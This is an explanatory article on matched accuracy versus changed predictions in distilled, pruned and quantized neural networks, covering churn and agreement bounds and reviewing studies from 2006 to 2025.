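# Matched accuracy and changed predictions in distilled and compressed networks

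## What equal accuracy does and does not say about two models

A classifier is a program that picks one answer for each input from a fixed list. For example, it might pick which of a thousand kinds of object a photograph shows. Most classifiers are neural networks. A network contains millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. For each input, the network assigns a probability to every answer on the list. The answer with the highest probability is its top-1 prediction, and accuracy is the share of test inputs on which that prediction is correct. A large language model also works as a classifier when it answers multiple-choice questions by picking from A, B, C and D.

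Large networks are expensive to run and hard to understand, so engineers and researchers make smaller or simpler versions of them. They usually check such a version by measuring its accuracy, but a version that is as accurate as the original can still behave differently. Two models can both score 80% while getting different inputs right, and where both are wrong they can give different wrong answers. Arithmetic largely determines how much the behaviour of two equally accurate models can differ.

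### Ways of copying a network

Knowledge distillation trains a new network, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method, which it takes from Hinton and colleagues. Both networks process the same inputs, and training reduces a penalty for any gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Many versions add a second penalty for missing the correct labels, but Stanton and colleagues left it out of their main experiments to study the copying alone. The teacher can be a single network or an ensemble, which is a group of networks whose probabilities are averaged. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could in principle match the teacher exactly.

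Quantization and pruning start from the original network's weights. Quantization stores or computes the network's numbers with fewer bits. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), for instance, compared 16-bit language models with 8-bit and 4-bit versions in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the rounding is coarse. Pruning deletes single weights, rows and columns of weight matrices, or whole layers. Both methods change the function the network computes, though sometimes only slightly, whereas faster software for the same network in principle leaves that function unchanged.

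A researcher who cannot follow what a large network does can also train a simpler, interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, to reproduce its outputs, and then study the rules instead. Stanton and colleagues mention medical diagnosis and sentiment detection in text as areas where people have tried this.

We can measure how often any of these copies is right and how often it gives the same answer as the original. Dutta and colleagues call the first kind of measure a capability metric and the second a distance metric. Stanton and colleagues use the word "fidelity" for how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, and they distinguish it from how well the student performs on new data. Accuracy can be measured only on inputs whose correct answers are known, but agreement can be measured on any inputs by running both models.

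### Counting the changes

Let f be the original, g the copy and n the number of test inputs. Then

agreement = (number of inputs x with f(x) = g(x)) / n

where f(x) and g(x) are the top-1 predictions, right or wrong. An input on which f(x) and g(x) differ is a changed prediction, and the share of such inputs is the disagreement, 1 − agreement. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists churn, jitter and Hamming prediction difference as other names for the same quantity.

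If each input has exactly one correct answer, it falls into one of five groups.

| Original | Copy | Share of inputs | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | r | yes |
| wrong | wrong, same answer | s | yes |
| wrong | right | b | no |
| right | wrong | c | no |
| wrong | wrong, different answer | w | no |

The original's accuracy is r + c and the copy's is r + b. Subtract one from the other and r drops out:

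change in accuracy = b − c

flip rate = b + c

disagreement = b + c + w

A flip is a changed prediction that goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, the copy gets 50 right that the original got wrong, gets 50 wrong that the original got right, and gives a different wrong answer on 30 more. The two models have the same accuracy, but the flip rate is 10% and their predictions differ on 13% of the questions.

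Sources differ on whether to include w in the count. Dutta and colleagues leave it out of their flips, partly because two models writing free text rarely produce the same wrong string, so including w would inflate the figure, and partly because users may care less about one wrong answer turning into another. They report that including it on multiple-choice tasks would raise their counts by a further 20 to 40%. On a task with only two possible answers, w is always zero because there is only one wrong answer, so disagreement and flip rate are equal. Notation also varies. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same counts, with b for right-to-wrong and c for wrong-to-right.

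All of these counts use only each model's top choice and ignore the probabilities behind it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models choosing between two options, where one assigns them 49% and 51% and the other assigns 51% and 49%. The models count as disagreeing even though their probabilities are nearly the same. Two models that put 99% and 51% on the same option count as agreeing, though one is almost certain and the other only slightly favors it. Measures that use the full probabilities capture such differences. The most common is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, weighted by the first.

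### The limits that accuracy sets

Accuracy does restrict disagreement, from both sides. The lower limit comes straight from the formulas: b + c + w can never be smaller than the gap between b and c, so the disagreement is at least the difference between the two accuracies. For the upper limit, note that two models which are both right have given the same answer. Wherever they differ, then, at least one of them is wrong, and the inputs on which they differ cannot outnumber the errors of the original plus the errors of the copy. In the letters of the table, the original's error rate is b + s + w and the copy's is c + s + w. Their sum exceeds the disagreement by 2s + w. So, writing "error" for an error rate,

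|error of f − error of g| ≤ disagreement ≤ error of f + error of g

with 100% as the cap if the right-hand side comes out higher. Below that cap, disagreement reaches its upper limit only when the two models never fail on the same input. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove the upper limit as a short lemma and conclude that nobody can infer disagreement from test accuracy; it takes a separate measurement.

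An original model and its copy that each get 800 of 1,000 inputs right can give different answers on anywhere from 0 to 400 of those inputs. At 400, the copy fails on 200 inputs that the original got right and gets right all 200 that the original got wrong, so accuracy stays at 80%. If both models instead fail on the same 200 inputs but choose different wrong answers on each, a fifth of the predictions have changed. The flip rate is still zero, because b and c count only the inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

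A classifier that is slightly more accurate than its predecessor can change almost as many predictions as one that is equally accurate. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) considers a classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. At best, the successor corrects errors on 1% of the data and makes no new ones, so 1% of predictions change. At worst, it corrects all of its predecessor's errors, which make up 10% of the data, and makes new ones on 9%, so 19% change. It also takes more checking in the worst case to show that the successor is better. When every changed prediction is a correction, checking ten by hand is enough for statistical significance. In the worst case, a changed prediction is a correction with probability 10/19, and almost 1,000 must be checked.

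The more accurate two models are, the fewer inputs they can differ on. Two models at 95% accuracy can differ on at most 10% of inputs, and two at 99% on at most 2%. Equal accuracy therefore guarantees close agreement between two near-perfect classifiers, but much less agreement between two language models that both score 60% on a benchmark.

### Why a raw agreement figure needs a comparison

The accuracies of two models limit how much and how little they can agree, so accuracy affects measured agreement even when neither model was trained to copy the other. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three separately trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, because their accuracies differ by 40 points. The 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%, because their error rates add up to only 30%. Someone who looked at agreement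 alone would conclude that the 75% model is a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model is, even though neither was trained to copy it.

One way to correct for this is to work out the agreement that two unrelated models would show. Suppose that the models have accuracies p and q, that their errors fall independently of each other, and that a model which is wrong picks evenly among the K − 1 wrong answers in a list of K. Both are right with probability pq. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and in that case the second lands on the first one's answer once in K − 1 times. So

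expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (K − 1)

Goel and colleagues build their similarity score on this formula, with the models' probabilities in place of bare top-1 predictions. An older version, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used to compare image classifiers with people, omits the division by K − 1, because it counts any input on which both are wrong as a match. For questions with four options the formulas above give these figures:

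| Accuracies | Lowest possible agreement | Expected if independent | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| 80% and 80% | 60% | 65.3% | 100% |
| 90% and 90% | 80% | 81.3% | 100% |
| 55% and 95% | 50% | 53.0% | 60% |
| 75% and 95% | 70% | 71.7% | 80% |

Both Goel and Geirhos then divide the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). The same observed agreement can therefore give very different scores, depending on the models' accuracy. On four-option questions, 91% agreement between two models of 80% accuracy gives 0.74, a strong resemblance. If both models have 95% accuracy, it gives 0.07, which is barely more agreement than expected by chance.

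However, two models can easily agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Even networks that share no weights tend to fail on the same inputs, presumably because some inputs are hard for all of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 language models on 14,042 four-option questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average over pairs was about 60%, compared with the one in three expected from random choice among the wrong options, and it was higher for more accurate models. A similar pattern holds for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) cites work by Mania and colleagues in which the share of images that two models both got right or both got wrong was about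 25 percentage points higher than independent mistakes would produce.

An agreement score above the independence benchmark is poor evidence that one model copies another. It is fairer to compare the score with the agreement researchers measure between separately trained networks, or with a control like the one Stanton and colleagues ran, in which they distilled a second student from an unrelated teacher.

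### Who needs agreement

Many people only want the most accurate small model for a fixed task, and for them it doesn't matter whose errors the model repeats. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy alone might be enough when the benchmark closely matches the intended use.

Changes in individual predictions matter when someone replaces a model that people already rely on. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024), which counts quantizing the weights as an ordinary model update, gives the example of a lender. After an update, the lender may refuse applicants whom the old model would have approved, even if the new model is more accurate on average. A hospital that updates a risk model may similarly change the treatment of individual patients. Other software may also depend on the old outputs, which *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang,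 Cotter and Rostamizadeh, 2022) cites as a reason to train the new model with the old one as its teacher. Dutta and colleagues view compression in the same way. Since the aim of quantizing a model is not to make it more capable, they say the quantized model should be a drop-in replacement for the original.

Even so, someone replacing a model does not object to every change. Cormier and colleagues want wins and as few other changes as possible, so in the notation above they welcome b and want c and w to be small. But when the two accuracies are equal, b equals c, so every gain comes with a loss on some other input.

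For someone who studies a stand-in to explain the original, b is as bad as c. A list of rules that gets right what the network gets wrong describes the network falsely on those inputs, however good the rules may be as medicine or text analysis. The stand-in's accuracy doesn't matter for this purpose, and Stanton and colleagues accordingly call fidelity crucial for it. High overall agreement is not enough, because the two models can still disagree heavily within a small set of inputs. Even perfect agreement would not show that they work the same way inside. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same sorted list for every input but get there by different steps.

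## Disagreement in retrained and pruned networks, 2006 to 2021

### Accuracy as evidence of copying

The researchers who first trained small networks on the outputs of large ones thought of it as moving knowledge from one to the other. Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced the method in 2006 as "model compression". They ran unlabelled data through a large ensemble, collected its scores and trained one small network on them, as Ba and Caruana (2014) describe in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* The small networks could have a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the approach with a different technique and wrote of compressing the knowledge in an ensemble into a single model. They reported surprising results on the MNIST handwritten digits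 and a significant improvement in acoustic modelling for speech recognition.

Ba and Caruana used the method to test whether deep networks need to be deep. They trained shallow networks to reproduce deep networks' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, a shallow network trained on the correct labels misclassified 21.8% of the test images. A network of the same size misclassified 14.2% when it learned from an ensemble of four deep networks, which had also scored a million extra unlabelled images for it. The ensemble itself misclassified 11.0%.

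They pointed out that a perfect mimic would make exactly the same predictions and mistakes as the large model, and argued that if a shallow network can mimic a deep one with high fidelity, the function the deep network learned does not have to be deep. But the results they gave to support this were error rates. By the limits in the previous section, two classifiers with error rates of 14.2% and 11.0% can disagree on anything from 3.2% to 25.2% of images. The experiment therefore showed that a shallow network can become much more accurate by learning from deep ones, but did not measure how closely it had copied them. Stanton and colleagues tested that directly in 2021 and found that students often fail to match their teachers.

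Researchers were already measuring agreement before 2006. Zeng and Martinez (2000), in *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers*, trained one network to reproduce the votes of an ensemble on 16 tasks. They reported that the network agreed with the ensemble on a high percentage of predictions and had similar accuracy. But Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that research on compression had focused overwhelmingly on the change in overall accuracy.

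### Churn between training runs

Engineers who regularly replace one classifier with the next also studied disagreement between models. Cormier and colleagues defined churn as the share of inputs on which two successive models disagree, and tried to reduce it. Their experiments used ridge regression, random forests and support vector machines rather than neural networks. In each case, the second version was trained on more data than the first. On one dataset, for example, the first version had 4,000 training examples with 84 features each, and the second had 5,000 with 89.

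Their remedy changes the second version's training labels. The new label mixes the correct label with the first version's output where the first version was right, and keeps the correct label but gives it less weight where the first version was wrong. This cut churn by 14% to 46% in all nine combinations of dataset and algorithm, and accuracy hardly changed.

Less churn usually made an improvement easier to confirm, though not always. For a support vector machine on Twitter data, the chance that hand-checking 100 differences would confirm the new version was better rose from 42% to 87%. For a random forest on the same data, it fell from 42% to 16% because there were fewer corrections for each new error.

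Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same neural network repeatedly on the same data, whereas in those earlier experiments the data changed between versions. Training starts from random weights, takes the examples in small batches in random order, and often crops or otherwise alters the images at random. To see which of these random choices mattered, the researchers trained a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-10 five times under each of several conditions. They fixed the order and the alterations by storing the data for the whole training run in advance.

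On ordinary processors, churn was 8.0% when nothing was fixed. Starting every run from the same weights reduced it to 5.7%, while fixing only the data order and alterations reduced it to 7.9%. Fixing the starting weights, data order and alterations together reduced it to zero. On graphics processors, whose arithmetic does not repeat exactly from run to run, churn was still 3.7% with everything fixed, and the runs' weights diverged within 100 training steps. Accuracy stayed between about 91.6% and 91.8% in all conditions.

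Bhojanapalli and colleagues then measured churn over ten ordinary runs on each of five image datasets. They also reported it separately for images a model had classified correctly and images it had misclassified. Those two rates are enough to work out b, c and w from the previous section. If the other model gives a different answer for a correctly classified image, that answer is wrong, so these images give c. Two runs of the same procedure are equally accurate on average, so b equals c, and the rest of the churn is w.

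| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn | Right to wrong (c), equal to wrong to right (b) | Wrong to a different wrong answer (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 61.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 15.4% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, so b + c + w can miss the churn figure by up to 0.2 points.)

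On ImageNet, the accuracy of the ten runs had a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points, yet two runs disagreed on about one image in seven. On nearly 9% of the images, one run was right and the other wrong, and these cases cancelled out in the accuracy score. The runs' mistakes were still far from independent, since two networks with 76% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would have disagreed on about 42% of the images.

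Part of this disagreement might come from near-ties, where a tiny change in the probabilities can change the top answer. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore also compared the full probabilities. They divided each network's probabilities by the largest one and took half the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks. The average was 35% on ImageNet, and they concluded that churn is more than an effect of picking the top answer. The probabilities therefore differ a good deal between runs, but an average over all images does not show how close the top two probabilities were on the images where the prediction changed.

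Bhojanapalli and colleagues also proved a connection between churn and the margin, here the gap between a network's probabilities for its first and second choices. Suppose one network prefers answer A to answer B by at least 0.3, and another prefers B to A by at least 0.2. Their probabilities for A and B must then differ by at least 0.5 in total. In general, if two networks choose different answers, the summed absolute difference between their probabilities is at least the sum of their two margins. (They state a slightly weaker version that uses the smaller margin.) Widening the margins or bringing the probabilities of different runs closer together therefore makes churn less likely.

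To widen the margins, they added a training term that rewards a network for concentrating its probability on few answers. This alone reduced churn on ImageNet only from 15.2% to 14.9%. To bring the probabilities together, they used co-distillation, which trains two networks side by side and penalizes each for differing from the other. They kept one network from each pair and compared it with networks from independent pairs. Co-distillation reduced churn on ImageNet to 11.5%, and both methods combined reduced it to 11.1%. On CIFAR-100, the combination reduced churn from 26.8% to 17.1%.

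Accuracy also improved, which reduces how much runs can disagree, but this can explain only part of the drop in churn. On CIFAR-100, the error rate fell by about an eighth, while churn fell by more than a third. The improvement required twice as much training, and more than one in ten ImageNet predictions still changed between runs.

A student trained from a new random start will differ from its teacher at least partly for the same reasons that two training runs of the teacher differ from each other, unless learning from the teacher's outputs removes those differences.

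### Distillation with the old model as teacher

Jiang and colleagues proposed distillation for exactly this purpose. The teacher is the model in use, and the student is its replacement, trained on the teacher's probabilities and on newer labelled data together. They showed that this is closely related to another problem, which is to find the most accurate new model that stays within a fixed distance of the old one:

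minimize R(h) subject to C(h) ≤ ε

Here h is the new model and R(h) its average loss on the correct labels. C(h) is its average divergence from the old model g, and ε is the amount of divergence allowed. For the usual loss function, with KL divergence as the distance, the solution takes a few lines. Write p for the true probabilities of the answers to a given input. (An input can have several possible answers if, say, two applicants with identical records turn out differently.) Let μ be the price that the constraint puts on each unit of divergence. Leaving out terms that do not depend on h, the quantity to minimize for each input is

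− Σ (p + μg) log h

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The minimum lies where h is proportional to p + μg. Scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, that gives

h = λp + (1 − λ)g, with λ = 1 / (1 + μ)

The best permitted model is therefore a weighted average of the true probabilities p and the old model's probabilities g. Distillation from the old model replaces each correct label with a weighted average of the label and the old model's probabilities, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Since the labels follow p on average, these targets average to λp + (1 − λ)g, so a student that fits them perfectly also solves the constrained problem. The right λ is unknown in practice, so Jiang and colleagues try several values and pick the one that gives the desired churn.

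The constraint applies to probabilities, so it limits the number of changed predictions only indirectly. Suppose the old model gives an answer a probability of 70% when the true probability is 40%, and there is only one alternative. The new model gives that answer 55% with λ = 0.5, which leaves the prediction unchanged, and 46% with λ = 0.8, which changes it. The result also assumes that the student can represent any function and has unlimited data. Jiang and colleagues prove a version for limited data, but its error terms shrink only as the sample grows.

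In most experiments, they trained an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on those plus 1,000 more, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They compared distillation with six other ways of reducing churn and with training from scratch. For each method, they took the setting with the lowest churn among those at least as accurate as the model trained from scratch. Distillation had the lowest churn on all 24 datasets in their two main comparisons, each of which used one network size. Its lead was less consistent across other network sizes and amounts of data. With only 100 initial examples, for instance, it came first in 48% of the tests on variants of MNIST.

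One of the methods it beat was a version of Cormier and colleagues' relabelling, which uses the old model's predictions only where they were correct. Jiang and colleagues object that this discards useful information. If the old model gave two answers nearly equal probabilities and the recorded label was the slightly less likely one, those probabilities may still have been accurate. On two datasets, churn rose when they gradually replaced the old model's probabilities with the recorded labels on examples it had got wrong.

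These results support the claim that distillation reduces churn more than the alternatives do, but it does not come close to copying the old model exactly. On CIFAR-10, the new model disagreed with the old one on 52.0% of test images after training from scratch and on 29.1% after distillation. Networks trained on so few images presumably make many mistakes, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. On fashion MNIST, an easier set of pictures of clothing, the figures were 18.5% and 11.9%.

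Jiang and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9, so every student learned partly from the correct labels and had a reason to depart from its teacher wherever the teacher and the labels conflicted. A student is trained purely to copy its teacher only when λ = 0. An engineer who wants an updated model has no use for that setting, but it is the relevant one for testing whether a student can match its teacher.

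### Images that pruned networks answer differently

Churn complicates any study of compression. If a pruned network and a dense one (a network with all its weights) come from separate training runs, they will disagree on many images even if pruning has no effect. Hooker and colleagues therefore compared populations of networks. For each dataset, they trained 30 dense networks and 30 more at each level of pruning. The pruned networks also started from random weights. At intervals during training, the procedure set the weights closest to zero to zero, until it had removed 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of all the weights.

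For every test image, they found each population's modal label, the one its networks predicted most often. An image is a pruning identified exemplar (PIE) at a given level of pruning if the pruned networks' modal label differs from the dense networks' modal label. Finding PIEs does not require the correct labels.

An image that shows both a canoe and a paddle illustrates why comparing modal labels removes most of the churn. Suppose every network, dense or pruned, has an 80% chance of answering "canoe" and a 20% chance of answering "paddle", depending on its random start. Two single networks will disagree 32% of the time, even though pruning has changed nothing. The modal label of 30 such networks will almost always be "canoe", whether they are dense or pruned, so the image is not a PIE. It becomes one if pruning shifts the chances enough to make "paddle" the modal label.

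Hooker and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, using 50,000 test images. They also tested quantized networks, which they trained at 32 bits and rounded afterwards.

| Networks | Accuracy | PIEs | Share of test images | Classes affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 1,819 | 3.6% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 2,193 | 4.4% | 170 |
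| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 3,073 | 6.1% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 5,136 | 10.3% | 637 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 2,019 | 4.0% | 58 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 2,193 | 4.4% | 144 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 2,093 | 4.2% | 119 |

Comparing populations does not remove churn completely. If networks split almost evenly between "canoe" and "paddle" on an image, two populations of 30 dense networks can have different modal labels by chance. A second dense population would show how often that happens, but the published counts include no such comparison. Rounding from 32 to 16 bits lowers accuracy by 0.03 points and should change very few predictions, yet the 16-bit networks produced 2,019 PIEs, more than the networks with 30% of their weights removed. It seems likely that most of the PIEs at light compression are images on which the vote was close anyway. The counts at 70% and 90% pruning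 are well above those at light compression and are much better evidence that pruning has an effect.

For the last column, Hooker and colleagues counted the object classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, using a 5% significance level. With 1,000 classes, about 50 would pass that test by chance. The counts of 58 and 68 are close to that number, while 372 and 637 are far above it. Among the classes that did change, the average loss was much larger than the average gain, so heavy pruning hurt some classes badly while overall accuracy fell only a little.

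The results on the other two datasets are less informative. On CIFAR-10, the number of PIEs rose from 114 of the 10,000 test images at 30% pruning to 216 at 90%, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 94.1%. The CelebA task was to tell whether the person in a celebrity portrait was blond. Hooker and colleagues report that 16.2% of the test images were PIEs at 90% pruning, that a dense network classified about half of these correctly, and that the dense networks' total error rate was about 5%. These figures cannot all be correct, because mistakes on the PIEs alone would amount to about 8% of all the test images.

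These percentages count images whose modal label changed, so they do not measure the disagreement between one network and its own pruned copy. That disagreement could be higher, because the modal label hides many changes. If pruning lowers the share of networks that label an image "canoe" from 95% to 55%, the modal label is still "canoe" and the image is not counted, even though many individual predictions have changed. The disagreement could also be lower, because a copy made by pruning a finished network starts from that network's weights, which should keep it closer to the original than a separately trained network would be. Hooker and colleagues had no such pairs among their pruned networks, since each was trained separately from the dense ones. Dutta and colleagues later compared individual language models with their own compressed copies and also found many changed answers despite nearly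 equal accuracy.

Pruning also had a larger effect on images unlike those in the training set. Hooker and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on photographs with added blur, noise and other damage. With 70% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by about 2% of its original value on ordinary images and by 10%, from 42.2% to 37.9%, on images with impulse noise, which resembles scattered black and white dots. With 90% removed, accuracy on the noisy images fell to 25.3%. Pruning had a much smaller effect on images that were made brighter or darker, so a pruned network that nearly matches the original on clean photographs may also do so for some kinds of damage but not others.

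Dense networks usually misclassified PIEs, so for most PIEs the paper's title is not quite right to suggest that pruned networks forget. On the PIEs found at 30% pruning, a dense ImageNet network was right only 26% of the time, against 79% on other images. At 90% pruning, where many more images qualify as PIEs, it was right on 40% of them. On CIFAR-10, a dense network was right on 41% of the PIEs found at 30% pruning and 51% of those found at 90%. Most of the ImageNet changes must therefore have replaced a wrong answer with the right one or with another wrong one.

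To find out what these images look like, Hooker and colleagues showed 1,230 ImageNet pictures to 85 volunteers. About half were PIEs, and the volunteers did not know which.

| What the volunteers saw | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Very similar classes to choose between | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.8% | 3.4% |
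| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.7% | 14.4% |

The biggest difference was in pictures that require a choice between very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab. Corrupted images were no more common among the PIEs than among other images, although the paper's appendix lists corruption as a typical feature of PIEs. For a fifth of the PIEs, the volunteers thought that the official label was wrong or could not be determined from the picture. On such an image, a change from "right" to "wrong" may not be a loss. If a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle and the official label is "paddle", a pruned network that switches to "canoe" is marked wrong for an answer that most people would accept.

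## Distilled students that do not match their teachers, 2021

Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Stanton and colleagues trained their students only on the teachers' probabilities, and they gave many students the same architecture as their teachers. On most tasks, a student still gave a different answer from its teacher on roughly 10% to 30% of test inputs.

### The loss, the measures and the control

A network converts its logits z into probabilities by taking exp(z) for each answer and dividing by the total. Distillation usually first divides the logits by a number τ, called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Three answers with logits 4, 2 and 0 get probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at τ = 1, and 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6% at τ = 4. Their order stays the same, so temperature never changes a network's top-1 prediction.

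For each training input, the student's penalty is

loss = − τ² Σ p log q

where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature τ, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The loss is lowest when q equals p. The factor τ² keeps the training signal from shrinking as the temperature rises. At very high temperatures, minimizing this loss comes close to minimizing the squared difference between the two networks' logits, so unlikely answers count as much as likely ones.

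Temperature matters because a large network classifies almost all of its training images correctly and with high confidence. At τ = 1, its output for a training image of a maple is nearly the same as the label "maple", so a student learns little more from it than from the label. A higher temperature gives more weight to the small probabilities for oak and willow, which differ between teachers.

Stanton and colleagues measured fidelity in two ways, both at τ = 1. One is agreement, as defined earlier. The other is the average over test inputs of the KL divergence from teacher to student,

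KL = Σ p log (p / q)

which is zero only if the probabilities match exactly. If a teacher gives two answers 70% and 30% and its student gives them 60% and 40%, the top-1 predictions agree but the KL divergence is about 0.02.

To measure how much agreement would occur without copying, the researchers used the same procedure to distill a second student from a different, independently trained teacher. Any agreement between this second student and the first teacher must arise because both are decent classifiers of the same kind. If the first student agrees with its teacher no more often than the second student does, distillation may have made it a better classifier but has not made it a copy.

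### An easy copy and a hard one

Distillation can produce a student that almost always agrees with its teacher. Stanton and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small five-layer network, on 200 of the MNIST handwritten digits, then distilled it into another network with the same architecture. For distillation they used either the 60,000 MNIST training images or up to about 700,000 images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student gave the same answer as its teacher on over 99% of the test digits.

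The teachers were trained on only 200 digits because a teacher trained on the full set would have been over 99% accurate, and any other good classifier would have agreed with it on almost every digit. The weak teachers were 84% to 86% accurate, so a student that disagrees with one on less than 1% of digits must have copied nearly all of its mistakes, including the specific wrong answers. The student was also no more accurate than its teacher, apart from variation between trials.

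The hard case was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of a hundred kinds of object. Teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network. There was no larger public collection of the same kind of photographs, so the researchers added up to 50,000 synthetic images from a generator trained on CIFAR-100. Adding more images increased the agreement between teacher and student, but it was still only roughly 70% to 75%.

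The churn figures in the previous section show how low this agreement is. In a related test at τ = 1, Stanton and colleagues found that ResNet-56 students disagreed with their teachers on about 27.5% of the test images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found 26.8% disagreement between independently trained CIFAR-100 networks. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 14.5% and 15.2%. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the small gaps mean little. Still, distillation from a single teacher with the same architecture seems to have brought the student hardly any closer to that teacher than separate training would have.

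### Closer copies that are less accurate

The ResNet-56 student was at first more accurate than its teacher. As the synthetic images brought the student closer to the teacher, its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

A student that is more accurate than a teacher with the same architecture cannot have copied it exactly. In the notation of the first section, the student's accuracy minus the teacher's is b − c, and a perfect copy, which repeats the teacher's mistakes, has b = c = 0. The accuracy gap gives only a minimum for the disagreement, and the measured disagreement was much larger. Stanton and colleagues also found this on ImageNet and on IMDB film reviews, which a text classifier had to label as positive or negative.

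| Dataset | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 0.064 |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% | 0.157 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |

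IMDB has only two possible answers, so every changed prediction changes whether the answer is correct, and b and c can be calculated from the table. With a single teacher, b + c is 13.5% and b − c is 1.0%. The student therefore corrected the teacher's answer on about 7.3% of the reviews and introduced a new error on another 6.3%.

An ensemble teacher is usually more accurate than a single network of the same kind, so a student may become more accurate by copying it more closely. On CIFAR-100 with a three-network teacher, adding synthetic images raised the student's accuracy slightly. It also raised the student's agreement with the teacher, but not beyond about 80%.

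Students also matched larger ensembles more often. In tests with up to 12 networks, agreement kept rising with the size of the ensemble, while the student's accuracy barely improved beyond four. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the probabilities of unlikely answers and makes them easier to match. Averaging may also remove the peculiarities of each training run, which would leave answers closer to those that most networks of this kind give. A student would agree with such answers more often even without copying.

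A single teacher can also have this kind of advantage over its student if the student has less data. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on a fraction of the data used to train their identical teachers. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a network trained on the correct labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and one trained on the teacher's outputs reached 60.8%. With all the data, distillation added only 2.1 points. Students that gained more accuracy over networks trained on labels also gained more agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%.

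Lanzillotta and colleagues see this as a reason to revise part of the 2021 conclusion, because most of the improvement from distillation accompanies closer agreement with the teacher. The two sets of results are consistent if the effect of agreement depends on how the teacher compares with what the student could achieve alone. Becoming more like the teacher improves a student that would do much worse if trained alone, but a student that would do about as well as the teacher can lose whatever it gained by differing.

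### Capacity, architecture and data

A student may fail to match its teacher because it is too small. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that larger and more accurate networks often make worse teachers. They attributed this to mismatched capacity, meaning that a small student cannot mimic a large teacher, and reduced the problem by stopping the teacher's training early.

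Limited student capacity cannot be the main cause in self-distillation, because a student with the teacher's weights would match it exactly. A single network may be unable to represent the combined function of an ensemble teacher, so Stanton and colleagues tried larger students. They report that doubling the student's depth raised test agreement by only 2% to 3%. Changing the type of network did not help either. With VGG-16, an older image architecture, agreement with a five-network teacher never exceeded 85%.

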